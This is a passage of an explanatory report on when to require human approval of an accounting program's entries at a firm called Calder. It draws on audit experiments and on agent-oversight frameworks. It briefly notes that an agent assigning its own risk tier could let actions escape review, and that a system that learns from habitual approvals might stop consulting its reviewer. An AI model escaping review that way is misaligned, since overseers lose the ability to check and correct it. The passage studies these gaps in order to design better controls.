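The clean sample would also understate the risk, because it would show no losses when the average loss across all the payments was $200. If a 30-second review of each payment had a 60% chance of stopping the fraud, the reviews would save about $1.2 million on average and cost $5,000. Approval can therefore be most valuable for a system that almost never makes a mistake, if its mistakes are large enough.

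Auditors are more likely to select large payments if they give every dollar, rather than every payment, an equal chance of selection. If they examine whichever payment contains each 100,000th dollar, they are certain to include any payment of $100,000 or more. This method is efficient, but it still finds large payments only after they have been made.

It also misses events whose recorded amount is small or zero. A change to a supplier's bank details has no dollar value, yet it could misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Calder should keep approval for these changes as well as for large payments, and preferably confirm the changes by calling a phone number it already had for the supplier.

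Some losses are too large for the firm to compensate. Citibank could bear a two-year risk of losing more than $500 million, but most companies could not. A firm that might not survive a mistake cannot rely on correcting it later, even if its average loss is small.

### Purchases in Pakistan and roads in Indonesia

Governments have compared prior approval with later checks for decisions made by human officials. In Punjab, Pakistan, officers who buy supplies for public offices normally need the accountant general's office to approve their paperwork before it pays the supplier. In 2021, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues reported an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. Some officers received more autonomy, including cash for small purchases without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that approvers could demand.

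Greater autonomy cut prices by an average of 9% without reducing the quality of the goods. Prices fell more where approvers tended to delay purchases until the end of the financial year. Paying officers for good performance had little effect, except where approvers did not cause delays.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and suggests that autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards may work better. The experiment varied the officers' autonomy and pay but not the later audits, so it supports the conclusion about checks before payment more strongly than the suggestion about audits.

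The result applies only partly to Calder. An officer with more freedom can look for a better price, but software won't start doing so because Brandt stops approving its entries. Her approval queue could still add a similar cost if suppliers charged more because of late payments.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied the effect of later audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Normally, the government audited about 4% of such projects. Olken told a random selection of villages that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

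Engineers measured theft by digging samples from the finished roads and estimating what each road had really cost. They could not account for 27.7% of reported spending in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, so most of the improvement must have come from the expectation of an audit, reinforced by early visits to some villages.

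The audits seem to have been worth their cost, since each cost $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing half or even a quarter of the projects might achieve most of the benefit for much less, but the experiment did not test this.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. Auditors found at least one violation in 90% of the villages they visited, but most violations were procedural, and very few, if any, could have supported a prosecution. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which may have replaced some of the theft.

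The experiment is good evidence that later checks can deter people who might steal. At Calder, these would be the employees who can change bank details or the software's rules. Announcing an audit would not reduce the software's unintentional errors unless it led the people who run the software to test it more carefully. The difference between the auditors' findings and the engineers' also shows the value of evidence from outside the paperwork.

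### Audits that discouraged auctions in Chile

Later checks can also push people into worse ways of working. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studied Chilean public bodies, which can buy goods through an open auction or directly from a supplier they choose. The government wanted more auctions because they are more competitive and because losing bidders have a reason to complain about unfair treatment.

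The national auditor used a secret score to help decide which bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff in the score were much like those just below it, but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. Those above the cutoff spent a smaller share of their budgets through auctions, by 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points, and a larger share through direct purchases, by 6.1 to 7.7 points. They justified more than half of the extra direct purchases as emergencies, an explanation that is hard to disprove afterwards. The effect on a body that was audited was presumably several times larger, though the data are too weak to show how much larger.

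The auditors' checklist probably explains this. It had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and between four and seven for direct purchases. Gerardino and colleagues had auditors record their work on 105 contracts. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct purchases, and auditors recorded twice as many infractions in them. Officials who ran auctions were therefore more likely to get into trouble, even though the government wanted them to use auctions.

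Formal penalties were rare, but 73% of the 213 officials who answered a survey thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. Removing prior approval would not remove the fear of blame from Calder either, and might just move it from the approval queue to the later audit.

This finding probably transfers better than the others because it depends on how people respond when some choices are checked more than others, as in the Polish employment offices, where staff were questioned only about their changes. A team choosing between two programs might likewise prefer the one that records less, since a detailed record gives an auditor more faults to find.

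Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors could check the same number of steps whichever procedure someone used, look harder at the excuse for taking the shorter one, or reduce the penalty for minor slips in the longer one.

### Mixed designs

Calder does not have to choose between approving all 10,000 entries and approving none. The table compares five arrangements, with invented but plausible workloads.

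| Arrangement | Monthly work | Who should answer for a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt approves everything | 83 hours, at 30 seconds each | Brandt, though she has little chance of finding many errors |
| Brandt approves only the riskiest 500 | 83 hours, at ten minutes each | Brandt above the threshold, and whoever set it for entries below |
| Brandt approves 20 defined batches | 10 hours, at half an hour each | Brandt for the limits, and the software's owner for entries that break them |
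| Entries wait for objections | About four minutes a day for each of 20 managers | The software's owner, unless a manager accepted a duty to check |
| Auditors check 299 entries and 30 planted errors | 27 hours, at five minutes each | The software's owner for its errors, and the auditors for careless checks |

A risk threshold lets Brandt spend the same 83 hours on the decisions where her review helps most. In ten minutes, she can open an invoice and read the service dates, so it is fairer to blame her for missing them. The threshold should not depend only on the software's confidence, which was 97% for entry 48213. It should also depend on the amount at stake and how hard the decision is to reverse, because a faulty model is less likely to get these wrong.

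Who applies the threshold also matters. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) divides an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may look up information on its own, an analyst must countersign medium-impact actions, and severe or hard-to-reverse actions need approval from a named person with a written reason. The main agent assigns the tier itself, so an action could escape review if the agent misjudges its risk. The agent records its reason for each choice, which helps an investigator later. For payments, a separate program with fixed rules would be safer, and it could add up several payments to one supplier so that nobody avoids review by splitting a bill.

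*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also has three tiers and suggests that software could learn the thresholds from its user's behaviour. If the user always approves web searches, the agent stops asking about them. This is sensible for web searches but dangerous where people approve out of habit. Brandt approves nearly everything without checking, so such a system might learn to stop consulting her.

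Batch approval saves more time because Brandt approves a rule with limits. On 1 March, she might approve all bills from 40 named suppliers that match an existing order, up to $5,000 each and $200,000 in total. Entry 48213 would have fallen outside the batch because it was for $12,000. The $200,000 limit also caps the possible loss, as long as a program other than the one proposing the entries enforces it.

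Zhao defends batch approval against the view that a person should approve every action separately. Separate approvals may encourage automation bias, and an auditor can still test whether each action fell within an approved batch. The batch needs real limits, though, because approving "everything the software proposes in March" would in effect delegate authority to the software. Batches also don't suit decisions that depend on individual circumstances, such as Cigna's denials.

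Calder could instead hold every entry for two days and post it unless somebody objects. The manager who ordered the press maintenance knew that it lasted a year, so that manager might have spotted the mistake in seconds if notified. This delay protects people more than a notice sent after the event. In the middle tier of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the agent acts without waiting for the user, who is notified afterwards. That is harmless for a draft email but not for one the agent has sent.

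The right to object works best when the person who receives the notice has something to lose. Olken also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, probably because workers wanted their own pay, while each villager had only a small stake in the materials. Anonymous comment forms reduced the missing money only when schools handed them out, because neighbourhood heads seem to have given their forms to the project's supporters. Calder should therefore send each notice to the manager whose budget will pay the bill, and send objections to someone other than the software's owner.

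A manager's silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the manager may have checked the entry or may have been on holiday. The log should therefore record "no objection" rather than "approved". Otherwise Calder would spread blame among 20 people who never accepted it. The firm should also lodge a few test objections to check that they stop an entry from posting.

Random checks with planted errors need the least preparation, and the share of planted errors that auditors catch helps estimate how many real ones they miss. Suppose auditors find two real errors among 299 random entries and catch 60% of the planted errors. The real error rate is then probably nearer 1.1% than the 0.7% they found, although with only two real errors the estimate is very rough.

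*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends combining planted errors with a limit on each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the limit, the firm must slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. At Calder, a sudden rise in large payments would then delay some of them instead of cutting Brandt's reviews from ten minutes back to 30 seconds. The executive who refused to hire another reviewer would have to answer for the delay.

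The same framework advises leaving some decisions to people. If Calder's clerks drafted 200 entries a month from the invoices, without seeing the software's version, they would stay in practice. Any entry on which a clerk and the software disagreed would also be worth investigating.
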